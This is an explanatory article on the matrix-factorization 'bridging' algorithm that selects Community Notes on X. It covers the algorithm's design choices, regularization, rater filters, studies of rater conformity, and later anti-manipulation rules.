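# Jay Baxter's bridging-based matrix factorization algorithm for Community Notes

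## What was the algorithm built to do, and how was it chosen?

Community Notes is a programme on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write short explanatory notes on posts and rate each other's notes. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch and took its present name in late 2022. A published algorithm, rather than an editor, uses the ratings to choose which notes the public sees. Its core is a matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large, mostly empty table of ratings using a few numbers for each rater and each note. Recommender systems use the same method to predict what a customer will like, but Community Notes uses it to find notes that people who usually disagree consider helpful.

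Jay Baxter, a machine-learning engineer at X who had worked on the company's recommender systems, led that part of the work. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview in the magazine Asterisk with Baxter, Keith Coleman and colleagues, he calls himself "the original lead of the machine learning, voting, and reward model work". The scientific account of the algorithm is the paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022). Its eight authors include Coleman, the product manager who started the project, and Baxter, who is the last-named and corresponding author. The paper does not specify which of them devised the factorization, and its acknowledgments include the whole engineering team. "Baxter's algorithm" is best read as shorthand for an algorithm that a team built under his technical leadership.

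### How a note reaches the public

Any post on X can receive a note, including advertisements, posts by heads of state and posts by X itself. To join, a user must have been active on X for six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Contributors earn the right to write notes, and they lose it if others keep finding their notes unhelpful.

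A contributor who thinks a post is misleading fills in a form to write a note. In the pilot version, which Wojcik and colleagues reproduce, the contributor selects what is wrong with the post (a factual error, an altered photo, old information, a joke that readers might take for fact) and then explains the problem in their own words, preferably with links to sources. Other contributors answer "Is this note helpful?" with yes, somewhat or no, and can tick reasons such as good sources, biased language or "Note not needed on this Tweet". In the pilot, a note needed at least five ratings before it could receive a label.

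The algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses: Helpful, Needs More Ratings or Not Helpful. Only Helpful notes are shown publicly, in a box directly under the post. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *An inside look at X’s Community Notes*, the page for a podcast with Coleman and Baxter, about 8% of proposed notes get this status. The status can change as more ratings arrive, and a note that loses support disappears again. A post's author can request additional review of a note but can't take it down.

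In *How Community Notes reduce viral misinformation*, a conversation with Coleman and Baxter at the TED conference (2026), Baxter showed a typical case. A post with a picture said that the USS Lincoln had been damaged, with casualties. The note underneath explained that the picture was AI-generated and listed what was wrong with it. Baxter thinks such detail is a large part of why people trust notes more than a generic warning label. Since 2025, outside developers have also been able to submit AI-written notes, which human raters judge in the same way as other notes.

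### Why not just count the votes?

Wojcik and colleagues wanted the algorithm to select notes that improve readers' understanding of the claims in a post and that a broad cross-section of users find helpful. A note can meet one of these goals but not the other. For example, a well-sourced note with a sneering tone will put off the readers who most need it. A thinly sourced note can also please a large group by repeating what that group already believes. A "helpful" rating therefore reflects both the note's quality and the rater's politics.

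A vote count cannot distinguish wide support from the support of one large camp. Suppose 100 people rate a note, and 90 of them belong to one political camp. If everyone in that camp approves of the note and everyone else rejects it, the note scores 90%. A note that 80% of each camp approves of scores only 80%. Any cut-off between those figures would publish the partisan note and hold back the one with wide support.

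The group of people rating a note is also likely to be lopsided, so a tally of ratings mostly reflects who rated the note. Most ratings in the pilot came from people who came across a post during their normal use of Twitter, so followers of the post's author were much more likely than others to rate its notes. Contributors also choose what to rate, and Wojcik and colleagues cite earlier research by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand, who found that Birdwatch contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side.

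A second problem is that X publishes the ratings and the code, so anyone who wants to push a note through can work out how many votes it needs and go and find them. Baxter said in the Asterisk interview that, because of this openness, "you can't just naively add up the votes".

### The 84% rule and its rivals

The team still started with a vote count. Coleman dates the idea for Community Notes to the end of 2019, when social networks relied on their own moderators and on professional fact-checkers. He thought both were too slow and too few, and much of the public did not want either to decide what was misleading. The team showed mock-ups of notes to hundreds of people across the political spectrum, and on 25 January 2021 it opened the pilot to 500 contributors. The pilot soon had 1,000 contributors, and the number stayed between 1,000 and roughly 10,000 for a long time. Notes appeared on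 a separate website, not on the posts. Coleman, quoted in Reason (2021), said they would stay there "while we build Birdwatch and gain confidence" in what contributors wrote.

Community Notes first used a supermajority rule, under which a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". That threshold was well above the 58% of all ratings that were "helpful" in the first 45 weeks. But the median note had just four ratings, and the minimum to pass was five. With five ratings, all had to be "helpful", since four out of five is only 80%. This meant that five friends could get a bad note passed or a single hostile rater could block a good one. Outside researchers soon pointed out that coordinated groups could abuse the rule, and Wojcik and colleagues accept the criticism.

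Baxter says the team could not know at the start which kinds of replacement algorithm might work, so it waited for real ratings from the pilot and tested candidates on those, plus some simulated attacks. It spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, the method Google used to order search results. PageRank gives a link more weight when it comes from a page that many heavily weighted links point to. In a rating system, the same logic gives more influence to contributors whom other well-regarded contributors approve of. This makes it hard for a crowd of new accounts to gain influence, but it does much less to limit partisanship, since members of a large camp can raise each other's standing.

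A PageRank-like prototype may have been dropped because it amplified biases. According to Podcasts Distilled's *An inside look at X's Community Notes* (2025), a third-party summary of the podcast, the pilot data revealed this problem, and the engineers then held an internal "bake-off" to find something better. A summary is weak evidence for such a detail, but Lenny's Newsletter lists a segment on "internal competitions". A reputation-based design would also fit Twitter's plans at launch, when Reason reported that the company would eventually favour notes by highly rated users.

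The 2022 paper describes the field of candidates more firmly, though not quite consistently: its main text counts eight algorithms and its appendix six. They included

- a weighted average of the helpfulness ratings;
- a score based on the reputations of authors and raters;
- a "crossover" score for approval across party lines;
- a score built from the reasons that raters tick on the form;
- more than one version of matrix factorization.

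The team gathered recent notes that did well under any of the candidate algorithms and, in December 2021, showed a selection to a random sample of Twitter users outside the programme. Some respondents saw a post alone and others saw it with its note, and the team compared how many in each group agreed with the post's main claim. A third group said whether the note was helpful. Matrix factorization did best on both measures, and the team put it into production.

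The paper documents the case for choosing matrix factorization over the 84% rule, but mostly not the case for choosing it over the PageRank variants. Its tables compare matrix factorization with the 84% rule and with the whole pool of notes in the survey, and give no separate results for the reputation, crossover or tick-box scores. The claim that it also beat those scores rests on the team's word, in a footnote to the paper and in Baxter's remark to Asterisk that the bridging algorithm "performed the best in these tests". He prefaced that remark by saying that such things are tough to evaluate.

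By the summer of 2022, the new algorithm was selecting the notes shown to a fifth of Twitter's US users, and in October the company began showing notes to all US users.

### Only public ratings, and no button

The team had already narrowed the choice by setting rules for itself. The strictest was that the algorithm must run entirely on public data, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Baxter told Asterisk that people looking for ways to detect agreement between opponents usually turn to posts, likes or other engagement. Twitter had enormous amounts of this data, but the team ruled it out. The same rule excludes the list of accounts a person follows, although Baxter does not mention it. That left contributors' activity inside the programme, above all their ratings of notes. Baxter calls the rule a "huge — but valuable — constraint" and says it led the team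 to matrix factorization, which can infer who tends to disagree with whom from the ratings alone.

He also thinks ratings are better evidence than likes. A rating helps decide whether a note appears, so raters have "skin in the game" and a reason to rate honestly. The same stake may tempt people to mark down accurate notes that hurt their own side, but this matters less than it seems for ordinary partisans, because the algorithm needs their partisan votes to estimate their viewpoints.

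Baxter's argument does not cover people who fake a viewpoint. Audrey Tang, who hosted the TED conversation, asked him about a hypothetical attacker who runs thousands of AI agents, half posing as left-wing and half as right-wing, lets them behave normally for months, and then has them "agree" on a false note during an election. Baxter replied that bridging by itself defends against the cruder attack, in which many accounts with one view pile on, but that the sophisticated version needs other defences, such as verified phone numbers and checks for accounts whose ratings are too similar.

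Pseudonyms were another way to get honest ratings. In the first design, contributors' names appeared on their notes. Contributors were uneasy about being publicly attached to a correction of, for example, the president, so the team switched to pseudonyms. According to extracts from the podcast in Lenny Distilled, people were also more willing to cross partisan lines when their real names were hidden, which helps because the algorithm depends on people doing so.

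The other rule is that X's staff cannot promote or remove individual notes. X's help page states that notes "cannot be edited or modified by our teams". Coleman and the designer Lucas Neumann defend this rule in the Asterisk interview. Neumann says the team has never changed the status of an individual note; it either leaves the whole system running or takes it all down. Coleman thinks a bad note reveals a fault in the system, which the team should then fix. He makes an exception only for notes that break the platform's general rules.

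At TED, Baxter gave his own reason for not having an override. He argued that people on both sides trust the notes partly because they can download the code and data and check for themselves that there is "no funny business", and an override would undermine that trust. Coleman recalled at the same event that colleagues in trust and safety were incredulous when they first heard the plan, and asked what would happen if there was a bad note. He replied that nobody would trust a tech company's opinion anyway.

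The rule leaves X with more control than the slogan suggests. Its engineers still write the algorithm and set the thresholds, and changing either can affect many notes at once. But the rule does stop X from quietly doing a favour for an angry politician or advertiser. It also makes mistakes more serious, since no one can simply remove a bad note. That fits with the view of Wojcik and colleagues, who preferred an algorithm that misses good notes to one that publishes poor ones.

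Baxter argues that bridging makes notes more accurate. Majority rule, he said at TED, "would just end up showing really biased notes". He reasons that on a divisive subject, somebody is always predisposed to reject a given note and will check every source before rating it helpful. He has suggested that the algorithm works almost better on polarizing topics than on calm ones, where raters may accept a note with a weaker source. This account of how raters behave is plausible, but it needs evidence, because people on both sides can agree on something false.

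If raters who usually disagree cannot agree on a note, it does not appear, even when it is correct. In the Asterisk interview, Baxter says such a note would probably have changed few minds, and Coleman adds that showing it could reduce trust in the programme. The team set out to publish the notes that would inform people on both sides, not to label every falsehood, though one can reasonably want more from a system for correcting falsehoods.

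### Where the name comes from

The phrase "bridging-based ranking" came from outside Twitter. Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, used it in a blog post on 4 February 2022, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (Belfer Center, 2022). He developed the idea that May in a longer paper, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), which defines it as ranking "that rewards behavior that bridges divides". He contrasted it with engagement-based ranking, which favours whatever keeps people clicking and so, he argued, tends to reward division. Twitter's team had tested matrix factorization in its December 2021 survey, before the method had this name. Ovadya cited Birdwatch as an early experiment in bridging-based ranking, and the Birdwatch paper adopted his term. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to Ovadya and note that it still has no fully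 rigorous definition.

Another of Ovadya's examples was Polis, an online consultation tool best known for its use in Taiwan. In a conversation on the transcript site SayIt, Tang said that Community Notes uses "the same bridging system design" that Tang and others had published years before. Both systems have the same aim and begin by factorizing a table of votes. Polis then groups like-minded participants and promotes statements that draw agreement across groups. Community Notes, as Wojcik and colleagues stress, instead gives each rater a position on a continuous scale.

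The difference between clusters and a continuous scale matters most for people near a cluster boundary. Two moderates with almost identical views may land in different clusters, so that their agreement counts as a bridge, while agreement between two people who are much further apart may not count because they share a cluster. With a continuous scale, nobody has to decide how many clusters there are or where each one ends, and agreement counts for more the further apart the raters are.

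## How do ratings become a score, and whose ratings count?

The 2022 algorithm fits a statistical model to the ratings, uses the result to exclude about half of the raters, and refits the model to the remaining ratings. A note's score is its intercept in the second fit.

### The model

The ratings form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "not helpful" as 0, and "somewhat helpful", which was added to the form later, as 0.5. In the pilot data that Wojcik and colleagues used, the average rater had rated only 21 of more than 15,000 notes.

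The model predicts the rating that rater *u* would give note *n* as a sum of four terms:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The global intercept, μ, reflects how readily raters choose "helpful" overall. The rater intercept, $i_u$, is higher for lenient raters. The product of the rater's and note's viewpoint factors, $f_u$ and $f_n$, accounts for approval that depends on the rater's viewpoint. If a note has a factor of 0.5, the model predicts that a rater at +1 will rate it 0.5 higher than a rater at 0 would, and a rater at −1 will rate it 0.5 lower. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the approval the other terms don't explain.

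Raters who tend to rate the same notes the same way end up with similar factors. The factors' signs are arbitrary, since reversing every sign leaves the predictions unchanged.

Of the four terms, only the note intercept counts as the note's score, and it is the same for everyone.

### Why the penalties differ

The algorithm looks for the values that minimize this quantity:

$$\sum_{u,n} e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

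Here $e_{un}$ is the error, the actual rating minus the predicted one. The other terms are the regularization, which penalizes large values. Without it, a handful of ratings could produce extreme estimates. The penalty is 0.15 on intercepts and 0.03 on factors, so a large intercept is penalized five times as heavily as an equally large factor. If viewpoint and quality could both explain why raters liked a note, explaining it by viewpoint therefore adds less penalty. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts so that a note would need approval from raters with a range of factors to get a high intercept.

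To illustrate the effect with made-up numbers, suppose the global intercept is 0.30, all rater intercepts are 0, and the raters belong to two camps, with factors fixed at +1 for Camp A and −1 for Camp B. The penalty applies once per rating. The best-fitting values for three notes are as follows.

| Ratings the note receives | Note intercept | Note factor | Intercept if both penalties were 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
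| Equal numbers from both camps, all "helpful" | 0.61 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Equal numbers, Camp A "helpful", Camp B "not helpful" | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Camp A only, all "helpful" | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The unequal penalties matter most when only Camp A has rated the note, because those ratings can't distinguish a good note from one that only appeals to Camp A. With equal penalties, the model would split the unexplained approval evenly between the two explanations. With the actual penalties, it assigns five-sixths of the approval to the factor, so the note still needs ratings from Camp B. When both camps have rated the note, the unequal penalties make little difference, because Camp B's ratings show whether the approval is partisan.

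In the earlier case of 100 raters, 90 of them from one camp, the same assumptions give the partisan note an intercept of 0.17, despite its 90% overall approval. The note that 80% of each camp likes gets 0.36, so the model reverses the order that a vote count would give. The lopsided audience still lowers that note's score, which would have been 0.43 with equal camps.

These figures assume that the penalty applies once per rating, which is one way to read the published formula. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model to X's public data and followed X's code, which gives each rater and note a fixed penalty regardless of the number of ratings. That makes the penalty weaker for heavily rated notes. Under this fixed penalty, the two notes in the lopsided example would score about 0.20 and 0.50 with 100 ratings. But the note that only Camp A rated would still score about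 0.12, because the split depends on the ratio of the penalties, not their size.

The example also assumes strongly partisan raters. If Camp A's raters were at +0.5 instead of +1, their unanimous approval alone would give a note a score of 0.29, and if they were at 0, it would give 0.61. The penalty keeps new raters near 0 until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, call this both a strength and a vulnerability. It prevents extreme estimates for people with few ratings, but it also means that the algorithm treats a partisan with a short history as neutral, and neutral raters' approval counts the most towards the intercept.

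Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried a simplified version of the algorithm on simulated ratings in a 2023 essay about Community Notes. Good notes that he had made extra polarizing scored lower than other good notes. Unlike the example above, his version also had to estimate the raters' factors, which is difficult because the model multiplies two sets of unknown numbers. The algorithm searches for the best values by gradient descent, making many small adjustments that each reduce the total. It can reach different solutions from different starting points.

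### Why only one line of disagreement?

A factor could be several numbers, each covering a different kind of disagreement, but Wojcik and colleagues used only one. Adding a second only reduced the error on ratings left out of the fitting from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. Because the dataset was so small, they also worried about overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in the data. They expected to use more numbers per factor as the programme grew.

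Andreou and Sirivianos think that one dimension is now too few. On 55.7 million ratings from a 2026 release, hundreds of times as many as in 2022, a second factor reduced the held-out error by about 6%, from 0.3085 to 0.2899, and a third reduced it only to 0.2892. The second factor's gain is not much larger than the 4% in 2022, but overfitting is a much weaker objection with so much more data.

They interpret the main axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two conservatives might disagree completely about whether to believe a public health agency. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have bridged that disagreement, but a model with one axis may place them at the same point and not count their agreement as bridging.

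Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second axis was a viewpoint or just a by-product of particular subjects. They estimated raters' positions without notes on COVID or Ukraine, then predicted how the same people rated notes on those subjects. Adding the second axis reduced the prediction error by a further 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first axis had. This is good evidence that raters differ in a second way that carries over between subjects, but weaker evidence that the difference is trust in institutions, because the axis in this test only loosely matched the one from their main fit.

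Goyal and colleagues defend using a single dimension on the grounds that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that extra factors may absorb noise when a typical rater has rated under 1% of notes. But the comparison with Congress is weak support, because votes in a polarized legislature can fit on one line even if the legislators differ on several underlying issues, as Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks showed in work cited by Andreou and Sirivianos. Andreou and Sirivianos also tested the concern about noise directly on held-out data, and found that a second factor does not add more noise than information on the 2026 data.

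### The cut-offs and the second fit

The original algorithm labelled a note Helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between stayed at Needs More Ratings. X has changed these rules several times since. In the worked example with two equal camps, a note reaches 0.40 if about 76% of its ratings are "helpful". All of Camp A and just over half of Camp B would be enough, so bridging does not require equal support from both sides.

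Before fitting the model, the algorithm dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. In the pilot data, that left 7,088 of 15,368 notes and 3,261 of 7,544 raters, but more than three-quarters of the ratings. The algorithm then used the first fit to give each note a provisional label, and used those labels to evaluate the raters.

A rater's helpfulness score was the share of their "valid" ratings that matched the provisional label. To be valid, a rating had to be

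- on a note provisionally labelled Helpful or Not Helpful;
- among the note's first five ratings;
- made within 48 hours of the note's creation.

The last two conditions stopped people from earning a good score by copying. A note had no label until it had five ratings, and X published the ratings only after 48 hours. The programme later relaxed the five-rating condition to include any rating made within the 48 hours and before the note's first Helpful or Not Helpful label.

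Raters needed at least one valid rating and a score of at least 66% to be included in the second fit. This is a crude test for people with few valid ratings. Someone with one valid rating scores either 0% or 100%, and someone with two fails after a single mismatch.

Raters who also wrote notes had to meet two more conditions, which counted only their notes with at least five ratings. They needed at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, and their notes needed an average intercept of at least 0.05. Together, the filters removed roughly half of the remaining raters and ratings, and 5,787 notes received final scores. The two conditions for note writers probably account for little of this reduction, since the Community Notes documentation page *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes each as affecting only a small percentage of people.

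According to the documentation, the filter is meant to favour people who are good at recognizing which notes people with different points of view will find helpful or unhelpful, and to make manipulation harder. The second purpose explains why the numerator of the rater score falls by 10 each time a rater marks a note as helpful and raters broadly agree that the note is harassment or abuse. Someone with 20 valid ratings, all matching, would drop from 100% to 50% after one such mistake and fail the test.

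The second fit drops raters who fail and counts the rest in full. Goyal and colleagues object that this gives all the remaining raters equal influence over note quality, whether they read the sources or just click. With the note's factor held fixed, its intercept is the sum of what remains of each rating after subtracting the global intercept, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term, divided by the number of ratings plus the penalty.

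### Does rewarding agreement make raters conform?

The filter treats disagreement with the outcome as a sign of poor judgement, though it could also be a sign of independence. Contributors who know that agreement is rewarded may start to rate notes to match the outcome they expect. The incentive became more visible in September 2022, when the programme introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual Helpful or Not Helpful status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

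In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues looked for a change in raters' behaviour by comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022. They ran X's own code week by week on the accumulated public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to estimate how each rater's viewpoint changed over time. They called the less populous side of the viewpoint scale the minority.

| Measure | Before | After |
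|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from 0 | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, for 1,202 established raters | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

The share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial subjects also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters, but their total activity did not fall. Tweets on non-controversial subjects became more likely to get a Helpful note, and the increase was about 9 points larger than for tweets on controversial ones.

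Alimohammadi and colleagues explain these changes with a model in which each rating is a weighted average of the rater's own opinion and the outcome they expect. Raters give their own opinion less weight when the note is controversial. The matrix factorization recovers the true note intercepts as the data grow if everyone reports honestly. But if raters shift their ratings towards the expected outcome, some intercepts are wrong however much data there is, and raters mildly on the minority side appear to belong to the majority.

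The mathematics is fine, but the evidence that this happened on Community Notes is much less conclusive. It is hard to isolate the effect of one policy in autumn 2022 because so much else changed. Notes became visible to all US users in October, Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of that month, and the US midterm elections followed in November. Alimohammadi and colleagues also point out that the programme relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time. Viewpoint factors are relative to everyone else's ratings, so an influx of new raters can move an established rater's factor even if that person behaves exactly as before.

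To try to account for the influx, they compare established raters with people who joined between October and January. Established raters moved further towards the majority, by 0.053 on average. With X's 2022 code, the minority's share of established raters fell by 6.6 points between October and January, compared with 0.8 points among the newcomers. With part of X's 2025 code, the fall among established raters was only 3.0 points, so more than half of the 6.6-point fall depends on which version is used. The comparison also begins after the policy did, for both groups. It shows that established raters drifted during those months, but not that Rating Impact caused the drift.

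Partisans may also face less pressure than the phrase "agreement with the majority" suggests. A rating affects a contributor's score only if the note ends up Helpful or Not Helpful, and a note that splits the two sides usually ends up as neither. A conservative who rejects every note that only liberals like would therefore lose little. Contributors who want to raise their scores might do better to avoid divisive notes, which rarely help them. That could explain the move away from controversial subjects without anyone misreporting their opinion, but it does not explain why the minority moved more than the majority.

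So the study gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, and its proposed remedy deserves attention even if the effect is smaller than it appears. Alimohammadi and colleagues would fit the model once, measure how far each rater's ratings typically fall from the predicted ones, and then fit it again with more weight on raters whose ratings are predictable, so a consistent dissenter would keep their influence. In a test on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

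Goyal and colleagues argue that this kind of weighting favours partisans over thoughtful moderates, who are harder to predict. A pure partisan is the easiest rater to predict because their every rating follows from their viewpoint factor. When the researchers calculated such weights from ratings in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, more extreme raters received sharply higher weights. This is a serious problem for an algorithm meant to limit partisanship, and better predictions don't resolve it, because partisan behaviour is what makes ratings predictable.

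Their alternative gives each rater a sensitivity to note quality, estimated after removing the effect of viewpoint. Raters get more influence if their remaining likes and dislikes follow the notes' fitted intercepts, and less if their ratings are pure partisanship or noise. On heavily rated notes, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. It also reduced the damage from simulated coordinated attacks. But the intercepts are fitted to everyone's ratings, so a contributor who wanted more influence would still have a reason to guess how others will rate a note.

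## How has the scorer changed since 2022, and can outsiders check it?

The scorer is the whole published program that turns ratings into note statuses. The factorization is still its main component, and a note still normally needs an intercept of 0.40 to become Helpful. But X now runs several versions of the factorization on different sets of ratings and has added rules that can delay a note or hold it back even when its intercept is high enough.

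AI-written notes go through the same human rating as other notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025), which Baxter co-wrote, proposed this process, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes it. In May 2026, AI-written notes made up 53.6% of Helpful notes, averaged over seven days, according to the online tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*.

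### Scores that might not last

An intercept based on a few ratings can change a lot when more arrive, and the factorization gives no margin of error. X therefore tests how far each intercept could move. It adds helpful and unhelpful ratings from imaginary raters at the extremes and in the middle of the viewpoint scale, and records the highest and lowest intercepts that result. By March 2025, according to the programme's official guide, X was using this test to reject notes early, marking a note Not Helpful if even its highest intercept was very low.

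Before a note appears, a separate model predicts whether it will soon lose Helpful status. The model is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability from facts about the note, and X trains it on every note that has ever met the Helpful criteria. These facts include the reasons raters ticked, how widely the supporters' viewpoints vary, and how many ratings of each kind came from raters with viewpoint scores above 0.3, below −0.3 and in between.

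On 18 March 2025, X added two more kinds of evidence, which were whether the ratings arrived in bursts and how people rated other notes on the same post. The second is useful because a rating can reflect what the rater thinks of the post. If raters have ticked "Note not needed" on three notes under an obvious joke, a fourth will probably get the same response.

The model originally delayed a doubtful note by 30 minutes. On 3 March 2025, X raised the maximum to 180 minutes and made every note wait at least 30. It also let the model delay up to 60% of the notes that eventually settle as Helpful, up from 25%. Since 18 March, a longer wait can end early if the prediction improves. While a note waits, X shows a preview of it to attract ratings. The model can only delay a note, because the factorization still determines its final status. A viral post can spread widely in three hours, but X accepted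 slower notes to reduce reversals.

Once a note is rated Helpful, it keeps that status unless its score falls more than 0.01 below the threshold, which normally means below 0.39. Without this rule, a note whose score moved between 0.399 and 0.401 would appear and disappear from one run to the next.

The other rule locks a note's status after two weeks. X's *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) lists it as ScoringDriftGuard, so it was in force by March 2024. In December 2024 X began applying it to notes from countries that had joined the programme more recently. The lock protects old notes from later changes in the code or the pool of raters, but it also preserves mistakes that nobody caught in the first two weeks.

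### Faults that a high score can hide

Raters who disagree about politics can still like the same note even if its source is bad. X asks raters for their reasons on the rating form, but the core factorization doesn't use them, so X added rules that do.

One of these rules, in force by February 2025, raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 if a note attracts an unusual amount of one kind of criticism. Criticism counts most when it comes from raters whose viewpoints are close to the note's, since they have the least political reason to find fault. A stricter rule covers notes that raters mark "Incorrect". The scorer estimates how likely each rater was to choose that label, given their viewpoint and the note's. If surprisingly many of the raters who were unlikely to choose it do so, the note needs a higher score, and the scorer can block the note entirely when the signal is strong (X, 2025).

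The scorer also runs a separate factorization to find notes that raters with different viewpoints agree are harassment or abuse. Agreement across viewpoints here counts against the note, and the scorer uses the result to penalize raters who marked such notes as helpful. On 23 February 2024, X began scaling that penalty with the strength of the agreement and applied it to more notes. A diligence score works similarly for careless notes, such as those with poor sources. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Stanford and X's Community Notes team, reports that the scorer still included tag-based checks for inaccurate and abusive notes in July 2026.

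Other rules count ratings from each side directly. Since 28 February 2025, a note has become Not Helpful if it meets three conditions:

- at least three raters with positive factors and three with negative factors have rated it;
- its average rating is 0.4 or less on each side;
- the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less.

A note with averages of 0.4 and 0.2 would therefore fail, but one with 0.4 and 0.3 would not. X did this to improve the quality of the proposed notes that contributors see.

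According to Selvam and colleagues, a Helpful note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, and sometimes more. Andreou and Sirivianos add that the note's factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5. These requirements help stop notes approved only by near-neutral raters on one side. They are still weak, because a rater at +0.01 counts as on the positive side.

### Different countries and subjects

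The 2022 algorithm learned one viewpoint scale from mostly American raters. That scale may be a poor measure of who disagrees with whom in a Japanese election. As the programme spread, X began fitting the same model to different subsets of the ratings and then reconciling the results.

| Model | Ratings it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Raters in established areas such as the US, on notes rated mostly in those areas | Sets the status of those notes |
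| Expansion | Also includes areas that joined recently | Sets the status of notes the Core model doesn't cover |
| Group | Raters in a particular region, country or language group | Looks for agreement within that group |
| Topic | Notes on one subject | Can hold back a note that another model would publish |

If the Core and Expansion models disagree, the Core model's result stands. X can therefore add a country quickly without letting that country's new raters change the standard for American notes, for example.

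Topic models, which X launched on 22 March 2024, deal with disputes that don't follow the main political divide. X's examples of words that identify a topic include "Messi" and "Ronaldo". A scale learned mostly from political arguments won't show which footballer a rater supports, so the scorer could mistake agreement between two Messi fans with opposite politics for agreement between opposing sides.

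The scorer first assigns posts to a fixed list of topics. If a note on a post contains one of a topic's seed words, the post and all its notes go into that topic, unless the words point to several topics. A classifier then trains on these examples and assigns posts that contain no seed word. During training, X removes the seed words from the text so that the classifier learns from the rest. The classifier can also remove a post from a topic if its seed word was misleading, but on 28 February 2025 X raised the score required for this from 0.85 to 0.99.

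The factorization then runs on each topic separately, without the filter that drops raters with low helpfulness scores, because a single topic has too few ratings. At launch, a topic model could only block a note from Helpful status. It did so if the note's intercept within the topic was below 0.25 or its factor was beyond 0.5 in either direction, provided that at least five raters from each side had rated it. Since 17 March 2025, a note that otherwise qualifies has had to wait for more ratings if the topic model doesn't yet have enough for a confident result.

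Group models could help small language communities most, but they don't cover all of them. Andreou and Sirivianos found 1,921 scored notes in Greek script in June 2026, and 1,885 had no modelling group in X's records. None of the 149 notes that X had published got its status from a Group model.

All these models still use a single number for each viewpoint factor. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which reran X's code, gives the same reason for this as the 2022 paper, which is to avoid overfitting. Selvam and colleagues have a different concern, that with more dimensions the algorithm might learn to bridge differences that don't matter, such as whether raters enjoy humour or a certain writing style. Agreement between two people with the same politics but different tastes in jokes would then count as bridging.

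This worry is fair when dimensions are added blindly, but it is less convincing against the second axis that Andreou and Sirivianos found, which carried over between serious subjects. They concede that part of this axis may be regional or linguistic, because X's modelling groups explain 7.1% of its variation among active raters, against 3.9% for the first axis. Separate Group models may already handle some of the regional or linguistic part, but a collection of one-dimensional models still can't represent two disagreements about the same note.

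### Raters who choose their targets

Contributors can rate whatever notes they like, so a group can agree to rate the same one. X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. It may drop their ratings altogether, or refit the model without them and see which notes' scores change most. X later extended the check to coordination between note writers and raters. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said these coordinated ratings no longer help a note become Helpful. That is stricter than Social Media Today's own interpretation, which was that the ratings are counted as if they came from one user.

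Honest people with similar views rate alike, as coordinated attackers do, so X has to decide how much similarity is too much. Lowering the limit helps catch careful groups of attackers but risks silencing like-minded communities.

Very active raters are a related concern, even when honest. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the top 1% of raters contributed 23.1% of all ratings. The scorer recalculates note scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and if a note then scores too low, it needs more ratings.

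For the newest of these defences, which X had deployed by July 2026, X invites randomly sampled contributors to rate notes they didn't choose themselves and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. According to the guide, the check applies to notes with at least eight such ratings. It blocks Helpful status if the invited raters' score is at least 0.15 below the full score and no higher than 0.30.

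For example, a note with a full score of 0.42 would fail if its score from invited raters were 0.25. A note with scores of 0.48 and 0.32, respectively, would pass despite the gap of 0.16, because 0.32 is above the limit. Some allowance for a gap is sensible because regularization pulls a score based on eight ratings closer to zero than one based on hundreds, even if both groups feel the same about the note.

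Random invitations make manipulation harder because attackers can't choose which of their accounts X will invite. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X samples 1% of contributors, an attacker needs 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample. The check protects notes with fewer than eight invited ratings less well, so those notes depend on the other safeguards.

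### The experimental Gaussian model

X's extra checks mostly make it harder or slower for a note to appear. But in November 2025, the company began testing a method called the Gaussian Model, which it said could help "surface many more helpful notes". A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, links the test to criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

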